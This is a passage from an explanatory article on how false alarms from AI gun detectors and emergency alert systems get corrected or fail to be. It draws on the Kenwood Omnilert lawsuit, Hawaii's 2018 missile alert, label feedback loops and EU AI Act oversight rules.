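A second message is a weak way to correct the first, because the recipient may be busy reading the first. Changing the original would be safer, because anyone who opened the old link would see "cancelled" across the picture. The lawsuit claims that the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after it had been cancelled, when such a label would have been in place. The inspector general made a similar recommendation, that everyone use Omnilert's app and see alerts in the same format.

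Adding even a good label to an alert doesn't change existing copies of it. The lawsuit alleges that the principal took a screenshot of the alert and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the precinct. A screenshot doesn't update when the alert does. The officers who responded were acting on a new report from a trusted source, and cancelling the original alert had no effect on that report. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control over an alert once police become involved. A correction then has to go through the police dispatcher as well.

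The number of recipients matters more than it seems to. Suppose each person who receives a cancellation has a 1 per cent chance of missing it. With n recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 5 per cent for five people and 14 per cent for 15. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. If each went to 15 people, somebody would be left with a live-looking false alert between one and two times a day. Nearly all of these people would do nothing about it, which is why such a weakness can last for two years before anyone notices. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

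Fewer recipients also means fewer people who might catch a wrong cancellation. The district could keep all 15 and have the system list those who haven't acknowledged the notice. The safety office had 11 minutes to telephone the principal.

The district also normally cancels these alerts. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four the police. The lawsuit presents this as a false-positive rate above 99 per cent, but Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Either way, the district sends about a hundred cancellations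 for every call to the police, so it has good reason to design the cancellation as carefully as the alarm.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The agency had been running an unannounced drill, and the employee later said he had mistaken it for a real attack. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, investigated and published a report that April.

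Officials established within a few minutes that nobody had launched a missile. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to any more phones. But phones that had already received the alert got no notice of the cancellation. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, which helped people who looked there. No correction went out to phones by the same route as the warning until 8:45.

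About 33 of the 38 minutes came after the cancellation. The agency had not planned for a false alert and had no correction ready to send. Its staff had to write one, decide which category of emergency message it belonged to, and consult the federal emergency agency. They could have done all this months earlier. Hawaii later prepared a correction message and required a second person to approve any alert.

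Kenwood had the automatic notice that Hawaii lacked, but the notice still didn't reach one person who needed it. Hawaii's agency had a harder task in one respect, since it had to reach more than a million people and couldn't telephone those who hadn't replied. When an alarm reaches that many people, the correction has to be as noticeable as the alarm and use the same channels. People who had taken shelter, perhaps away from a television, were most likely to get the correction on the phone where they had received the warning.

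Some corrections can only arrive after people have acted on the false report. On 4 December 2025, the US Geological Survey's automatic warning system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and warnings reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. No earthquake had happened, and the agency withdrew the report. An earthquake warning gives people seconds to get under a table, so they have to act before anyone can check it. After the correction, people know they can get up and don't need to look for damage or injured relatives.

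People near Carson City could soon tell for themselves that the ground had not moved. In the Bay Area, some 200 miles away, a real earthquake of that size might have caused little or no shaking, so feeling nothing was weak evidence and people depended more on the official correction. Transit operators can set trains to slow down automatically when an earthquake warning arrives. A correction then has to reach machines as well as people, and somebody has to decide when the trains may speed up.

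Some actions are hard to reverse, which is a reason to choose the first one carefully. AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) records another Omnilert alert in the same Maryland district, after which police found no threat. Students who have moved to another part of the building can walk back. But if one of the Kenwood students had run or reached into his pocket, police might have shot him, and no correction could have undone that.

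### What a dismissal teaches the detector

A dismissed alert can also change how the system treats later pictures. The maker can label the dismissed picture "no gun" and add it to the examples from which the software learns, or a manager who sees hundreds of dismissals can raise the threshold for an alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), calls this systemic oversight, in which people review many outputs together and change the software, the task or the organisation. In real-time oversight, a person corrects one output, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report.

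The two kinds of work need different information. A safety official who sees an alert has to decide whether to call the police. A "no" may mean that the object was a bag, that it was a toy gun, that the picture was too blurred to tell, or that a police officer was carrying a real gun. Only the bag is a clear example of "no gun". If the maker labels all four "no gun", it will teach the software that some things that look exactly like guns are harmless. Alerts about such things are the nuisance alarms described earlier, and the official needs a separate button for them.

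Even a few hurried dismissals can do a lot of damage if software is trained on them. Suppose a system raises 10,000 alerts, of which 50 show a real gun, 40 in plain view and ten partly hidden. The reviewers confirm all 40 guns in plain view but dismiss six of the ten partly hidden ones. Six wrong labels among 10,000 is an error rate of 0.06 per cent, which would pass any audit of overall accuracy. But for partly hidden guns, the training data now contain six examples labelled "no gun" and only four labelled "gun". Software trained on these labels will become less likely to raise an alarm when a gun is partly hidden.

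The error is then hard to notice, because reviewers only check footage that raised an alarm. If the new version flags only half of the partly hidden guns, reviewers never see the other half, and the next set of labels contains even fewer correct examples. Meanwhile, reviewers dismiss fewer alarms, so the system seems to have improved.

A maker can break this cycle by having a second person review a sample of dismissals without time pressure, and by checking some footage from periods when the system raised no alerts. It can also keep a fixed set of pictures of real guns, including some that are hard to recognize, and reject any new version that finds fewer of them. All this costs money, and a school district can't easily do it alone, because it will rarely if ever have a confirmed gun on its own cameras.

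Raising the threshold would have been a poor response to Kenwood. If the alert scored 90 per cent, as the lawsuit alleges, only a threshold above 90 would have prevented it, and the system would then have missed real guns that scored lower. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert over the same product, alleging that it did not detect the attacker's handgun before he fired, according to NewsChannel 5. No court has ruled on that claim either.

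The score itself deserves investigation. If most alerts the district received had scores near 90 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent of them required a police response, the score would be badly miscalibrated. However, one alert isn't enough to establish this, and the published figures don't include the other alerts' scores.

### Switching the detector off

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania chose a simpler correction in 2026 and turned off its weapons detector. The system, Wi-AI, used sensors near the entrances instead of cameras. The sensors measured how people and the things they carried disturbed Wi-Fi signals, and software checked for patterns associated with concealed weapons. The system had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking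 everyday items for guns* (2026).

The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, and its superintendent said the system fell far short. Even that target was low for this job. If "95 per cent accurate" meant that the detector wrongly flagged one unarmed student in 20, a school with 1,000 students would have 50 false alarms every morning, and staff would soon let everyone in without checking.

Several things made it easy for Hempfield to stop using the system. It was on trial, and its developer, CurvePoint, described the school as a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back. It also still has its earlier walk-through detector, so turning off the new system didn't remove any protection people had been relying on.

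Baltimore County's position is harder. The students want a court to stop the district from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), the district says it still uses the system in all its schools. After the incident, a county councilman said officials had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district's update did not describe them. Outsiders can't compare the system's benefit with the harm of another armed response without knowing how many guns it has found that people would have missed.

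Pausing a monitor also creates a danger if people don't hear about it, because staff who take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong may continue to do so after someone has turned it off. The announcement therefore has to reach everyone who received the monitor's alarms, including the night shift.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

Gaube and colleagues divide the conditions for effective oversight into those for noticing a problem and those for acting on it. To notice a problem, a person must have the right information, detect it and interpret it correctly. At Kenwood, the cancellation was on the principal's phone, so the failure was in detection. Sending more messages would have added information without making any of it easier to see.

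To act, a person needs the authority, skill and willingness, as well as enough time and the means to do it. The central safety staff at Kenwood had all of these when they cancelled the alert. Nobody at the school system had the means to call back a police car. The officers on the scene had the power to stop. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture but didn't look at it before they drew their guns.

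Giving operators the authority to override a system may not be enough. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor, notes that they may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A school safety official who cancels an alert about a real gun may never be forgiven, while one who sends the police to investigate what turns out to be a bag of crisps can say that he was being careful. An employer that wants staff to cancel alerts they believe are false has to say in advance that it will defend them if a reasonable cancellation proves wrong.

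The same paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where people lacked knowledge and preparation. Pilots had received little information or training about an automatic system that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down, and they struggled to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Responsibility can also blur when several people share it. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a form for organisations and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the work to the other. The exercise shows that the form can reveal such gaps on paper, but it did not test whether organisations that fill it in make fewer mistakes. For a school, the most useful line on the form would probably be the one that names who may reopen a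 cancelled alert. Omnilert says that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, but if the cancellation was wrong and a principal can see a gun through the window, she must be able to call for help at once. A better rule would let her reopen the alert on new evidence, and have her telephone the safety office first if she has only the same picture.

Training at Kenwood was limited. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance records. The district says that it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The inspector general recommended training twice a year.

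European law will require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category the law defines by listing uses and products. Makers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
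- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as some in policing and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

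Of these requirements, awareness has the weakest evidence behind it, since Skitka's training about automation bias reduced commission errors but came nowhere near eliminating them. The power to override is more concrete, because an inspector can ask an operator to demonstrate it. The officials in Maryland had that power and used it within two minutes, but other people had already received the output, and Article 14 does not mention such people.
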